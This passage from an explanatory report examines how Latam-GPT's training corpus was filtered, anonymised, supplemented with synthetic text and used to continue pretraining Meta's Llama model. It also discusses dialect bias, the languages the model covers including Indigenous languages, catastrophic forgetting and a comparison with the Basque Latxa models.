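The harm this does depends on the task. Llama 3.1 70B processes standard Spanish well and can recognise a clear explanation of an unfamiliar custom. For the educational filter, the bigger problem is probably the type of text. People use dialect most in conversations, song lyrics, jokes and football forums. Few of these are suitable for a classroom, so even a grader with a perfect command of Chilean Spanish would reject most of them.

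Perplexity affects dialect more directly, as the example of *once* shows, and it affects old documents too. From the 1840s until 1927, Chile used its own reformed spelling, with *jeneral* for *general*, *lei* for *ley* ("law") and *i* for *y* ("and"). Records of nineteenth-century congresses are full of such spellings. A modern model would give them high perplexity, and a filter that treated high perplexity as a sign of poor quality would penalise the kind of archive that the partnerships brought in. Such a filter could not easily distinguish the old spellings from scanning errors.

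Developers don't have to remove all high-perplexity text, though. *BERTIN* (2022), a project to train a Spanish model efficiently, scored web pages with a simple statistical model trained on Spanish Wikipedia. It sampled more heavily from the middle of the range, on the reasoning that very low scores tend to mean short, repetitive text and very high ones may mean poor text. It still included some pages from both extremes. Ankner and colleagues got their best results with high-perplexity text in one collection and middle-range text in another. Neither project tested the effect on dialects.

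CENIA started with web pages that RedPajama's compilers had already run through CCNet, a pipeline that removes repeated paragraphs, identifies the language and scores each page by its perplexity under a language model trained on Wikipedia. A page in strong dialect could therefore have received a poor score before it reached CENIA, or been left out of the Spanish section if the software misidentified its language.

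The clearest evidence that quality filters favour some groups' writing comes from English. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt the kind of filter OpenAI used for GPT-3 and applied it to articles from US school newspapers. Articles from larger schools in wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas tended to score higher. The filter scored text by its resemblance to Wikipedia, books and popular web pages, so the result applies more closely to CCNet's scores than to CENIA's classifier.

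Filters for offensive language can remove more text in some dialects than in others. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examines C4, a web dataset whose makers deleted every page containing a word on a blocklist. It estimates that the list removed 42 per cent of documents in African American English and 32 per cent in Hispanic-aligned English, but only about 6 per cent in White-aligned English.

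The ILIA report says that CENIA also filters out offensive content, but doesn't explain how. A blocklist would be especially error-prone in Spanish, because the same word can be vulgar in one country and ordinary in another. *Concha* is obscene in Argentina and Chile but means "scallop" in Peru, so blocking it would remove Peruvian seafood recipes. Blocking *huevón* would remove much everyday Chilean conversation. A classifier that uses the whole sentence would make fewer of these mistakes.

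The team has reported no test of whether its filters penalise dialect, speech or older writing. The ILIA report says the ethics team is responsible for verifying that the data is free from bias, but describes no method or result. A corpus of hundreds of billions of tokens is unlikely to meet that standard, and the model card more realistically warns that Latam-GPT may reproduce biases in its training data.

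Outsiders could run part of this test. RedPajama is public and records the address of each page, so a researcher could compare the shares of .cl, .mx and .es pages that passed the educational filter. A lower pass rate for .cl pages could reflect bias against Chilean Spanish, but it might also mean that Chilean sites contain more shops and fewer lessons, so comparing similar kinds of site would help. A more direct test would be to score the same passage written in neutral and Chilean Spanish. That requires the classifier, which was not in LatamGPT's list of models in late July 2026, but CENIA has published code for the method, so a well-equipped university could train a replacement.

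### Removing personal details

The ILIA report calls CENIA's anonymisation process "rigorous" and says the team responsible includes specialists in ethics and digital rights. The report does not name the software, list the kinds of detail it looks for or give an error rate.

A simple search will catch most Chilean and Brazilian identity numbers, which have a fixed format with check digits, and most email addresses, which contain an @ sign. Names are much harder to find, so developers usually use a model to mark them, then replace each one with a general label or an invented name. Such a model may miss Mapuche or Quechua surnames if it was trained mainly on Spanish newspapers.

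Some names also have to stay in the training data. "Important figures" is one of the subjects on the model card, and a model trained without the names of Gabriela Mistral and José Donoso would be useless for the question about Chilean books that ChatGPT answered badly. The software must keep Mistral's name while removing that of the neighbour in the Chiloé memoir. It must also distinguish between Benito Juárez the Mexican president, the borough of Mexico City named after him and a private citizen with the same name. A cautious system would delete the names of local writers and musicians who are not famous enough to be on its list of exceptions, and these are the people global models already cover least.

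Removing a name doesn't always hide a person's identity. If a memoir mentions "the only midwife in the village in 1973", anybody from the village will know who it was. Court judgments and oral histories contain many descriptions like this, and deleting them all would leave little of the text.

Even a good anonymisation process misses many documents at this scale. If one in ten documents in *red_pajama_es_hq* contained a private person's details, and the software handled 99 per cent of those documents correctly, about 129,000 would still expose somebody. Latam-GPT's card for that dataset does not mention anonymisation. Anyone can download the files and search them for phone numbers or email addresses to check quickly whether the team cleaned the dataset before publishing it. This check would not show how well CENIA anonymised partners' text, because the team may have handled court records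 and private archives more carefully than public web pages.

### Synthetic text for the gaps

After removing this material, CENIA added text written by a language model. Arriagada of the ethics team told AP that the purpose is "to address underrepresented areas", which could mean subjects, places or both. Neither Arriagada nor Florez says which model wrote the text, what instructions it followed or how many tokens it produced.

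Some of the synthetic text is probably in the 60-billion-token blend of high-quality and question-and-answer material, since people rarely write questions and answers in such quantities. If that whole blend were synthetic, it would make up a fifth of the training text. The real share could be far lower, or higher if the general blend also contained synthetic text.

The method of generating text matters more than the amount. If CENIA gave a model a real document, such as a Honduran school textbook, and asked for questions and answers about it, the facts would come from Honduras. This worked well for the LatamQA questions, which a model wrote from Wikipedia articles. But the style would still change. A model rewriting the Chiloé memoir would probably change the neighbours' speech into standard Spanish, so the training text would gain another account of the legends but no more examples of how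 people there talk.

The riskier method is to ask a model to write about Honduras from memory. Its output would be least useful on the subjects where CENIA needs most help, because its own training text covered them badly. If asked for a hundred articles about Chilean food, it might repeat the mistake García noticed and describe sopaipillas with honey in several of them. Latam-GPT would then learn the error from what looks like a Chilean source. Stereotypes, such as men in ponchos, could return in the same way.

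Rare material also tends to drop out of synthetic text. If a word makes up 3 in every 10 million words of a model's output, the chance that it never appears in a million words of synthetic text is about e^(−0.3), or 74 per cent. Shumailov and colleagues found in a 2024 *Nature* paper that models trained repeatedly on other models' output gradually lose rare material. Their experiments went through several generations, and the damage was milder when they kept some of the original human text. CENIA used a single round of synthetic text and mixed it with a large amount of human writing, so the harm should be much smaller.

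Careful instructions and reviewers from the country concerned can each reduce these problems, and CENIA may well have used both. If it marks the synthetic documents when it publishes the corpus, researchers will be able to check a sample for errors and see which countries' coverage depends most on synthetic text.

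## Which languages the corpus covers

Latam-GPT supports Spanish, Portuguese and English. According to StudioRose95's copy of the model card, the model may also write in other languages, but doing so well was not a priority for this version. People in Latin America also speak some 550 Indigenous languages, 186 of them in Brazil, according to *Crossing Borders Without Crossing Boundaries* (2025). Latam-GPT supports none of these, although some reports suggest otherwise.

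### Spanish, Portuguese and English

CENIA has not published how the 297 billion tokens divide between Spanish, Portuguese and English. TeleSemana mentions only Spanish and Portuguese, but this is probably an oversight, since Florez shows web text in all three languages and Karmim and colleagues also mention English. Brazil has about a third of the people in the 20 places on the model card, so if the regional text followed population, it would contain about twice as much Spanish as Portuguese. The share of English can't be estimated in a similar way.

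Brookings says Latam-GPT draws on a corpus "spanning over 1,500 languages", which is almost certainly a mistake. Meta lists eight supported languages for Llama 3.1. The developers of Switzerland's public language model gave the same figure of 1,500 for their own training text in 2025, and the Brookings article also discusses that model, so Brookings may have confused the two.

Removing English from the corpus would be risky, even though the corpus is meant to correct the dominance of English. Most of Llama's knowledge of science, programming and reasoning came from English text. If the new training text contained only Spanish and Portuguese, the penalty would not measure damage to the model's English, and some of that knowledge might be lost too. When the text includes some English, changes that damage the model's English raise the penalty, and training tends to reverse them. Florez's slides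 make the same general point, that text similar to the original training data helps to prevent catastrophic forgetting.

English text can also be regional. Researchers publish a great deal about Latin American health, wildlife and economics in English, and English is the main language of Puerto Rico's federal court. But every token of general English takes the place of a regional one. If English made up a fifth of the corpus, that would be about 59 billion tokens, 37 times Uruguay's share if tokens were allocated by population.

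### Varieties of Spanish and Portuguese

The model card describes a special focus on Latin American variants and registers. Differences in vocabulary are the easiest to notice. Brookings gives three slang words for a boy or a man: *pibe* in Argentina, *cabro* in Chile and *cara* in Brazil. Some words also change meaning between countries. According to *Crossing Borders Without Crossing Boundaries*, *guagua* means a child in Chile and several other South American countries, but a bus in Cuba.

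Grammar varies too, especially in how people address each other. These are common ways to say "you have" to friends:

| Place | To one friend | To several friends |
|---|---|---|
| Mexico City | *tú tienes* | *ustedes tienen* |
| Buenos Aires | *vos tenés* | *ustedes tienen* |
| Santiago, in casual speech | *tú tenís* | *ustedes tienen* |
| Madrid | *tú tienes* | *vosotros tenéis* |

Register is how formal language is. A Chilean who texts *tenís* ("you have") to a friend would write *tienes* in a job application. Brazilians often say *a gente vai* for "we're going" but write *nós vamos* in a formal report. Theses and court judgments therefore contain few of these casual forms.

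Training on enough Argentine text makes *tenés* more likely after *vos*, but it doesn't necessarily change what the model writes by default. Suppose 10 per cent of the informal verbs in Llama's Spanish text were *vos* forms and CENIA's corpus raised this to 25 per cent (both figures are invented). A model that always chose the most likely form would still write *tienes* when the prompt gave no clue to the reader's country. The extra text would help mainly when the prompt did give one, for example by using *vos* or asking for text for readers in Buenos Aires.

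The forms of Spain are a different case, because nearly all of Latin America uses *ustedes* instead of *vosotros*, so text from every country pushes the model in the same direction. *VectraYX-Nano* (2026) reports that its tiny Spanish model for cybersecurity used *ustedes* by default in conversation, and attributes this to the film subtitles in the training text, many of which are in Latin American Spanish. This observation was informal, and the planned test of regional usage gave all three models a score of zero because the software looked for the questions in the wrong field.

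CENIA sorts documents by country and subject, but no account of the project mentions labels for language variety. A country label is a poor substitute, since a Chilean court judgment and a Chilean football forum would both be labelled "Chile". Labels help the people who select the text, but the model can use them only if the developer includes them in what it reads, for example in a line at the top of each document. CENIA has not said whether it did this.

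It is hard to label a text's regional variety of Spanish after it has been collected. *La Leaderboard* (2025), a public ranking of models for Spanish and other languages of Spain and Latin America, includes tests in the Spanish of Spain, Mexico, Argentina, Chile and Uruguay. Its developers did not know where all the samples came from, but they estimated that less than a quarter of the Spanish datasets were from Latin America.

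Karmim and colleagues' test includes questions about dialects, but these measure what a model knows, not how it writes. Mistral-large answered 75 to 80 per cent of the Brazilian questions correctly in categories with few examples, such as "Dialect" and "Fictional character", below its overall score for Brazil.

### Conflicting accounts of Indigenous languages

CENIA probably left Indigenous languages for later, although Brookings reported in November 2025 that the training corpus included them and mentioned the grammar of Quechua, Guaraní and Mapudungun, the language of the Mapuche people. In September 2025, Álvaro Soto had told WIRED that the first version concentrated on cultural information about ancestral peoples "rather than on the language itself". At the launch, AP reported that the project planned to add Indigenous languages later, and the model card from mid-2026 lists none as supported.

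Soto's statement is more credible because he runs CENIA and was describing a limitation of the project. The Brookings article also gets the model's size wrong, giving it about 50 billion parameters instead of 70 billion. CENIA's separate translators for Rapa Nui and Mapudungun may explain the confusion over languages. Context describes that work alongside Latam-GPT, but as another of the centre's goals.

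Some text in Indigenous languages probably got into the corpus anyway. Spanish documents quote songs and prayers in these languages, and many Paraguayans mix Guaraní and Spanish in the same sentence. Alexandra García told The World that Indigenous communities were among the sources, though they may have contributed in Spanish. An outsider could look for signs of Indigenous-language text by comparing the perplexity of Llama and Latam-GPT on the same pages of Quechua. A much lower perplexity for Latam-GPT would suggest that the corpus contained a useful amount of Quechua.

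The model card lists "Indigenous peoples" as a subject, and text about a people is very different from text in their language. A Spanish article on the *nguillatun*, a Mapuche ceremony, can teach a model what happens at it and when, but not how to understand a prayer in Mapudungun or answer a Mapudungun speaker who asks about a hospital appointment. Outsiders such as missionaries, anthropologists and government officials also wrote much of the Spanish material, so the model may learn to describe Mapuche people mainly as others see them. Soto's examples in WIRED were the Aztecs and the Incas. Text about those empires is mostly history, and may contain little about the millions of people who speak Nahuatl or Quechua today.

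### CENIA's Rapa Nui and Mapudungun translators

CENIA has done more for Indigenous languages outside Latam-GPT. The Internet Society Foundation, a charity that funds internet access, gave CENIA $200,000 for a translation project that ran from May 2023 to May 2024. The grant covered four communities, one on Rapa Nui (Easter Island) and three that speak varieties of Mapudungun.

On Rapa Nui, CENIA worked with the island's language academy and with anthropologists from a group at Chile's Catholic University. The Internet Society's *From Rapa Nui to South America* reports that the team showed the translation tools to native speakers and learners and collected their comments. Jackeline Rapu, who heads the academy, says the language is in crisis and the project has been very useful. The Internet Society, which helped pay for the project, also says community members can now get health and education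 resources in their own language, but it gives no figures for use.

The translation systems were built from existing models. The grant record describes extending the largest open-source translation engine to 204 languages. That engine is probably NLLB-200, which Meta built for about 200 languages, so adding the four new ones would make 204. CENIA also adapted mT5, a multilingual model from Google.

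Developers use a code to tell such a model which language to write. These models had no code for Rapa Nui or Mapudungun, so CENIA reused the codes of other languages. Its *mt5 large spa rap* uses the code for Māori, a related Polynesian language, for Rapa Nui. Its *mt5 large spa arn* uses the codes for Ayacucho Quechua, Northern Sotho and French for three ways of spelling Mapudungun. The code is only a label, but a model that has already learned Māori may learn Rapa Nui more easily.

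The cards for these two translators give neither the amount of training text nor any scores, so we can't judge their quality from the cards. For comparison, FLAG Lab's *Machine Translation for Colombian Indigenous Languages* reports BLEU scores of 1.47 from Spanish into Inga, a relative of Quechua, and 4.62 in the other direction. BLEU measures how many word sequences a translation shares with a human one, on a scale from 0 to 100. It is harsh on languages with long words, because one wrong suffix makes the whole word count as wrong, but these scores are still very low. CENIA's translators may or may not do much better.

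### Why Indigenous languages are hard to add

The number of speakers is not the main obstacle. The Inter-American Development Bank tested five AI systems in several languages, and IDB's *El desempeño de la inteligencia artificial en el uso de lenguas indígenas* gives these average scores out of 10 for command of the language:

| Language | Score |
|---|---|
| Catalan | 8.62 |
| Basque | 7.58 |
| Quechua | 4.53 |
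| Nahuatl | 3.70 |
| Aymara | 3.08 |
| Guaraní | 2.68 |
| K'iche' (Guatemala) | 0.42 |

Guaraní has several million speakers and Basque has about a million, but Basque has newspapers, a public broadcaster, university courses and a large Wikipedia, all of which produce text. Many Indigenous languages are mainly spoken, and for some of them the longest digital text is a translation of the Bible. Systems newer than the five the IDB tested may do better, but the same shortage of text affects them.

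*A Resource for Computational Experiments on Mapudungun* (Duan, Fasola and colleagues, 2019), one of the larger resources for the language, provides 142 hours of conversations about medical treatment, with transcripts and Spanish translations. At 100 words a minute, that is about 850,000 words, which even at four tokens per word would be only about 0.001 per cent of Corpus 1.0. CENIA could repeat the conversations many times in training, but the model would then learn a lot about illness and little about topics such as school or fishing.

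People write Mapudungun in at least three spelling systems (Unificado, Ragileo and Azümchefe), which divides this small amount of text further. The language's name is *mapudungun* in Unificado and *mapuzugun* in Ragileo, and a model has to learn that they are the same word. The problem is common enough that Ahumada (2022), in a computing thesis, built a tool to detect which system a text uses.

Rapa Nui has a less obvious version of this problem. Its glottal stop, a catch in the throat, can be typed as an ordinary apostrophe, a curly quotation mark or a special letter. In the Internet Society's article, *re'o* ("language") has an apostrophe in the academy's name and the special letter in the name of Rapa Nui Language Day. A computer treats the two spellings as different words, though readers would hardly notice the difference.

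Then there is tokenisation. Llama's tokeniser has a fixed vocabulary of about 128,000 pieces, which Meta chose largely by how often they appeared in its training text. It builds any other word from smaller pieces, down to single bytes if necessary. Take *vānaŋa*, which means "word" or "words" and appears in a Rapa Nui school vocabulary list in Currículum Nacional's *Programa de Lengua y Cultura de Pueblos Originarios Ancestrales*. A plausible split, which may differ from Llama's exact one, is:

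*palabras* → palabras (1 token)

*vānaŋa* → v + ā + na + ŋ + a (5 tokens)

The Rapa Nui word has six letters but takes up eight bytes, because *ā* and *ŋ* need two each, so it could split into at most eight tokens. None of the five pieces means anything by itself, so the model has to learn from very few examples that the sequence means "word". Longer sequences also take more computation to process. If all Rapa Nui text split the way this word does, García's 2,050-character page would need about 1,700 tokens, compared with about 510 in Spanish. The real difference would be smaller, because many Rapa Nui words contain only plain letters.

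Mapudungun is also difficult to tokenise because its speakers build long words from many meaningful parts. *Kimlan* ("I don't know") consists of *kim* ("know"), *la* ("not") and *n* ("I"). A tokeniser that splits it into *kim* and *lan* hides the "not" inside a piece that looks like an unrelated word. Ahumada's thesis includes a program that divides words into their meaningful parts, and developers could use a similar one to prepare training text.

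CENIA could add new tokens to Llama's vocabulary, but the model would have to learn each one from scratch, which again requires text. There is no sign that CENIA added any for the first version.

### Plans in late 2026

CENIA has announced no date for adding Quechua, Guaraní, Aymara or any other Indigenous language to Latam-GPT. TeleSemana's October report on the agreement with Microsoft does not mention these languages. In the Brookings article, a CENIA manager says that representing the region's full diversity will probably take at least a decade.

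Other organisations are moving sooner, mostly with smaller and more specialised systems. In El Alto, Bolivia, the engineer Juan David Ramos Cadena built Luzi, an Aymara-language assistant. ABC Color's *Luzi, la asistemte de IA que habla aimara* (2026) reports that people already use it in shops, education and security to help Aymara and Spanish speakers communicate. Ramos Cadena plans phone versions and wants to add Quechua and Guaraní, according to Panamericana Televisión's *Luzi* (2026).

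The company Monarca Lab and Brazil's WideLabs are training a language model on some of Mexico's roughly 68 Indigenous languages. Semana's *Entrenan una inteligencia artificial para hablar lenguas indígenas* (2026) reported in November that they expect results in about a year. IDB mentions a project called GuaranIA, which aims to build models for Guaraní. Neither project is part of Latam-GPT, though CENIA could in principle use their text or methods if the groups agreed.

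### Who decides what happens to a language

More text would solve many of the technical problems, but speakers may not want to provide it. AIthropology Lab's *Una lengua no es un evento* (2026) draws on the work of Yásnaya Elena Aguilar Gil, a Mixe linguist from Mexico, and on Indigenous digital activism there. It presents choosing a language's technologies as a collective right, which includes deciding whether the language should go into an AI model and on what conditions.

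The dispute has a precedent in Chile. In 2006 Mapuche leaders took Microsoft to court for translating Windows into Mapudungun without their people's permission. Microsoft had worked with the Chilean government and presumably thought that was enough.

CENIA's strongest example of community involvement is its work on Rapa Nui. The language academy took part for two years, and its president wants the collaboration to continue. For Latam-GPT itself, the project relies on its ethics team and on permission from those who supply text. This does not amount to a collective right, because an institution can agree without consulting the communities that speak the language.

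Open release makes the conflict worse. Once CENIA publishes a model trained on a community's language, the community can't remove the language from it, and Meta's licence lets companies build products with the model. The licence for CENIA's larger Mapudungun translator, *nllb-200-3.3B-spa-arn*, gives some protection by forbidding commercial use, though CENIA probably inherited that licence from Meta's NLLB. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, goes further and uses a licence meant to keep Māori in control of its language data.

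Staying out of the corpus also has a disadvantage. If AI systems become a normal way to deal with schools and clinics, speakers of a language that no system supports will have to use Spanish there, as they often do now. Rapu argues that the Rapa Nui translator helps young people reconnect with a language that has very few fluent speakers left.

A developer who accepts collective control still has to work out whom to ask. On Rapa Nui, CENIA could go to the academy. Mapuche communities live across southern Chile and Argentina and have no single language authority that all of them accept, and even choosing one of the three spelling systems can mean taking sides.

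## How the corpus was added to Meta's Llama model

CENIA continued Llama's pretraining in two phases, first on a broad mix of text and then on a smaller, more selective one. In the team's experiments, this kind of training made the model lose a good deal of general knowledge. The team tried to limit this loss by adding science and mathematics text and training more gently, but its slides include no figures on how well that worked.

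### Why CENIA did not train from scratch

Training a model of this size from scratch would have cost more than twice the $550,000 budget reported at the launch. Florez compares the two options:

| | Continued pretraining | From scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 300 billion | 2 trillion |
| Operations | 1.26 × 10²³ | 8.4 × 10²³ |
| Time on 128 Nvidia H200 processors | 6 days | 39 days |
| Cost | $360,000 | $1.2 million |

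The operation counts come from a standard estimate:

compute = 6 × parameters × tokens

For each token, every parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its prediction. Working out how to change the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much arithmetic, which brings the total to six operations. For the continued run:

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (300 × 10⁹) = 1.26 × 10²³

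The times in the table are too optimistic. They match what the H200 would achieve if it ran constantly at Nvidia's headline speed of about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. The rated speed for ordinary 16-bit training is about half that, and large runs often reach only around 40 per cent of the rated speed. At that rate, the continued run would take about four weeks on 128 processors or two weeks on 256. The slides mention both processor counts.

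The costs are also inconsistent. The from-scratch run comes to $10 per processor-hour and the continued run to almost $20. Florez may have priced the continued run on 256 processors for six days and the from-scratch run on 128, which would explain the difference almost exactly. At the same hourly rate, training from scratch would cost 6.7 times as much, or $2.4 million against $360,000, so the case for adapting Llama is stronger than it appears in the slides.

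The amount of text was also a constraint. A common rule of thumb, from a 2022 DeepMind study, is that a model trained from scratch needs about 20 tokens per parameter. A 70-billion-parameter model would therefore need about 1.4 trillion tokens, but the final corpus supplies only about four tokens per parameter. By the same rule, the corpus alone would suit a model of about 15 billion parameters.

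### How 2 per cent of the text can change a model

The corpus is only about 2 per cent the size of Meta's original training text, but it is more important than that figure suggests. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical paper, roughly half of the original tokens were general knowledge, 25 per cent mathematics and reasoning, and 17 per cent code. The remaining 8 per cent, or about 1.2 trillion tokens, covered every language other than English. CENIA's corpus is about a quarter that size. If Spanish and Portuguese made up a quarter of Meta's multilingual text (a share assumed here for illustration), the corpus could have nearly doubled the amount of text in those languages. Meta's data also stopped at the end of 2023, so any later events in the corpus were new to the model.

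CENIA's corpus also has more influence because the model was trained on it after Llama's original text. Suppose that the original text contained 900 sentences about sopaipillas with honey and 100 about sopaipillas with mustard, and that CENIA's corpus contains 20 and 380 respectively. Honey is still more common overall, by 920 sentences to 480. But during continued pretraining the penalty depends only on the new text, where mustard is the correct continuation 95 per cent of the time, so most updates make mustard more probable. How far the probabilities move depends on the number and size of the updates.

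Meta saw a similar effect when it trained on a small amount of mathematics text at the end of pretraining. Its 8-billion-parameter model's scores rose by 24.0 per cent on one mathematics test and 6.4 per cent on another. The 405-billion-parameter model hardly improved, probably because it could already do most of what the extra text taught. The lack of improvement in larger models is less of a worry for regional facts, since even a very large model can't work out the name of a village festival that was missing from its training text.

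A model's internal activity can also reveal the order of its training data. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) trained a small Llama model on six similar datasets in sequence. A simple classifier using the model's internal activity could then distinguish names seen early in training from names seen late about 90 per cent of the time. This shows that models could treat recent text differently, but not that they trust it more.

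*The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) reports that including specialised text from early in pretraining gave benefits that later training did not reproduce, even when developers mixed in general text to prevent forgetting. CENIA could not add its corpus that early because Meta had already finished Llama's initial pretraining.

### The two phases

CENIA trained the model in two phases, first on a general blend of 240 billion tokens and then on 60 billion tokens of high-quality and question-and-answer text. These phases closely follow a recipe from the chip company Nvidia, which Parmar, Satheesh and colleagues (2024) developed on a 15-billion-parameter model and described in *Reuse, Don't Retrain*. One of Florez's slides includes the line "Reuse, do not re-train".

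Parmar and colleagues tried different ways of spending 300 billion extra tokens. The scores are averages over four tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming:

| Training text | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 48.9 |
| Original mixture throughout | 51.5 |
| Mixture with questions and answers throughout | 53.4 |
| Original mixture for 250 billion tokens, then questions and answers added for 50 billion | 54.3 |
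| Final recipe, after adjusting the blends and the schedule | 56.1 |

Questions and answers help because they give the model practice in retrieving what it has stored. An encyclopedia article may mention in passing that mazamorra morada comes from Lima, while answering a question about the dish's origin requires the model to recall that fact. Parmar and colleagues expected that introducing such unfamiliar material at the start, when each update is larger, could make training unstable. They got better results by saving it for the end.

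Questions and answers made up only 10 per cent of Nvidia's first version of the "question-and-answer blend". If CENIA used the same proportion, its second phase contained about 6 billion tokens of questions and answers, and the other 54 billion could have been ordinary books and articles.

The slides show an accuracy figure of "9%-16%" next to the continued run. This figure matches Nvidia's results and is not Latam-GPT's own improvement. Parmar and colleagues report a relative gain of 9 per cent over further training on the original mixture, and of 16 per cent over the starting model after a trillion extra tokens.

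CENIA also faced a harder problem than Nvidia, because it did not have Meta's training data and was deliberately training the model on different text. Nearly all of Nvidia's extra text came from the same sources as its original training data, so its model was at little risk of forgetting what it had learned. That model's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, rose from 59.3 to 63.8 per cent.

### The learning rate

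The learning rate controls how much each update changes the model. In its simplest form, the rule for one parameter is:

new value = old value − learning rate × gradient

The gradient measures how much the penalty rises or falls when that parameter changes. With a gradient of 2, a learning rate of 10⁻⁴ changes the parameter by 0.0002, and a rate of 10⁻⁶ changes it by 0.000002. A high rate lets the model learn quickly from new text but overwrites more of what it learned before.

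Developers usually lower the rate as training goes on. Florez's slides describe a cosine schedule, in which the rate falls slowly at first, faster in the middle and slowly again at the end. For a run of *T* tokens that ends at zero, the rate after *t* tokens is:

rate = ½ × starting rate × [1 + cos(π*t*/*T*)]

If one such curve covered all 300 billion tokens, the learning rate would have fallen to about 10 per cent of its starting value by the time CENIA switched blends at 240 billion. Parmar and colleagues got their best result by switching when the rate was at 20 per cent, and scored 1.1 points lower when they waited until 10 per cent. CENIA may therefore have introduced its best text a little too late for it to have its full effect. The team could have avoided this by raising the rate at the switch, and a partly garbled label on the slide ("125%") may refer to such an increase.

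The starting learning rate is uncertain. The slide with the schedule gives 10⁻⁷ as "moderate" and 3 × 10⁻⁷ as "higher", but a chart of the team's experiments shows 10⁻⁴, 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁶. Meta's peak rate for the 70-billion-parameter Llama was 1.5 × 10⁻⁴. A run at 10⁻⁷ would have changed the model very little, while a run at 10⁻⁴ would have changed it almost as strongly as Meta's original training did at its peak rate.

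### What the model forgot

In the team's experiments, the model's accuracy on MMLU fell from 73 to 63 per cent. MMLU consists of four-option multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from law to physics. Random guessing would score 25 per cent, so the model's lead over guessing shrank by about a fifth, from 48 points to 38.

Florez presents the drop as an example of what can go wrong. The slide doesn't identify the training run or the language of the test, so the final score should not be taken as that of the published model. The starting score is lower than the roughly 79 per cent that Meta reports for Llama 3.1 70B, which suggests that CENIA ran the test differently. The size of the drop is therefore more informative than either score. The published model did keep some of the loss, since vgaraujov found that it scored below Llama on most general tests in Spanish.

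Part of the loss can come from what the Latin American text leaves out, even if nothing in it contradicts what Llama had learned. To choose the next token, a model scores every token in its vocabulary, using a separate row of parameters for each. Training lowers a token's score slightly whenever a different token is correct. A token that appears often in the text regains its score, but the score of one that almost never appears keeps falling.

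*A Deafening Silence* (2026) traces forgetting mainly to the rows for tokens that the new text rarely contained, based on experiments that froze different parts of models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. In Latam-GPT's case, these tokens could include programming and mathematical symbols, or English technical terms. Changing one setting of the training algorithm for the output layer removed between 39 and 68 per cent of the forgetting in models of up to 12 billion parameters. The paper came out after CENIA had released its model, and nobody has reported trying the method on a model as large as Latam-GPT, but it would be cheap to test on the next version.

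### Replaying science and mathematics

The usual remedy for forgetting is replay, mixing some of the old training text, or similar text, into the new. *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* tested this on Llama-type models with 100 billion tokens in each language, a scale not far from CENIA's, and found that it made learning more stable and prevented forgetting.

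CENIA replayed science, technology and mathematics text. This was sensible because mathematics, reasoning and code made up about 42 per cent of Llama's original mixture and are probably scarce in library books and records of congresses. The replayed text would help less with other subjects that MMLU tests, such as US history or moral philosophy.

The team combined replay with lower learning rates. Its chart of MMLU and HellaSwag (a test of common sense) labels one run with a rate of 10⁻⁴, and two runs with replay at 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁶. The chart has no readable scores, and even with them it would be hard to tell which change helped, because the labels show no run with replay at 10⁻⁴ and none without it at the lower rates. A model trained at 10⁻⁶ might keep its old knowledge because training has barely changed it.

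Florez calls the problem "Forget vs. Adaptation". A lower learning rate protects Llama's knowledge of physics, but it also limits what the model learns about Honduras. Replay has a similar tradeoff because it uses up part of the training budget. If a fifth of the 297 billion tokens were replayed text, about 238 billion would remain for text from the region.

However, *The Finetuner's Fallacy* cites work by Kotha and Liang in which replaying general text made models learn the new material up to twice as efficiently. Developers can also choose the replayed text more carefully. *When to Review* (2026) argues that sampling old examples evenly wastes training on material the model still retains, and proposes scheduling reviews the way flashcard programs do for students.

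A model can reach low perplexity on the new text and still lose abilities it had before. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2025) adapted models to new languages with and without English in the training data. Including English made no difference to perplexity on the new language, but the models trained without it soon lost much of their ability to learn a task from examples in the prompt. CENIA was therefore right to check MMLU and HellaSwag as well.

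### A comparison with Latxa

Latxa, a family of Basque models from the HiTZ research centre at the University of the Basque Country, is one of the closest comparisons because it also adapts Llama. *Latxa* (Etxaniz, Sainz and colleagues, 2024) describes the first version, which trained Llama 2 on 4.2 billion tokens of Basque, plus 0.9 billion of English so that it would forget less of what it had already learned. The 70-billion-parameter model's average score on Basque tests rose from 35.9 to 61.1 per cent. An early 7-billion-parameter version trained without the English text scored 13 points lower on a reading test than the version trained with it.

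For a later version, Sainz, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages*, started from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, which Meta had already trained to follow requests. They used about 3.5 billion tokens of Basque, roughly one eighty-fifth of CENIA's corpus, together with English examples of instructions. These are some of the results in Basque:

| Test | Llama 3.1 70B Instruct (%) | Latxa 70B (%) |
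|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the Basque Country | 53.5 | 77.7 |
| Knowledge of the wider world | 83.5 | 87.4 |
| Basque language exams | 43.6 | 68.0 |
| MMLU | 68.5 | 68.9 |
| Average of nine tests | 68.1 | 77.5 |

The first two rows are the most relevant to Latam-GPT. Latxa's score rose by 24 points on local knowledge but by only 4 on the wider world. If it had simply understood the questions better because they were in Basque, both scores should have risen by similar amounts. Llama had less room to improve on the wider world, but not so little as to explain the whole difference. The model seems to have learned many local facts from a fairly small amount of concentrated text.

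Latam-GPT probably won't improve this much. Etxaniz and colleagues put Basque at 0.035 per cent of Common Crawl and Spanish at 4.6 per cent, so Llama was already far better at Spanish than at Basque, and it probably held more facts about Latin America than about the Basque Country. Latin America's twenty countries also have many more dishes, towns and writers to learn about.

Sainz and colleagues compared many training recipes on the smaller Latxa models. The models that started from Llama Instruct got better at Basque but somewhat worse at English and Spanish.

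Adding more text later brought smaller improvements. HiTZ's *Latxa-Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct-v2*, the model card for a version trained on an extended corpus, reports that scores rose from 68.0 to 73.3 per cent on the language exams, but only from 74.2 to 75.1 per cent on trivia.

### Whose preferences the fine-tuning carries

Little is known about the examples CENIA used for supervised fine-tuning. StudioRose95's copy of the model card describes them only as meant to help the model follow instructions, hold conversations and be useful in language tasks in Spanish, Portuguese and English. It does not specify how many there were or who wrote them.

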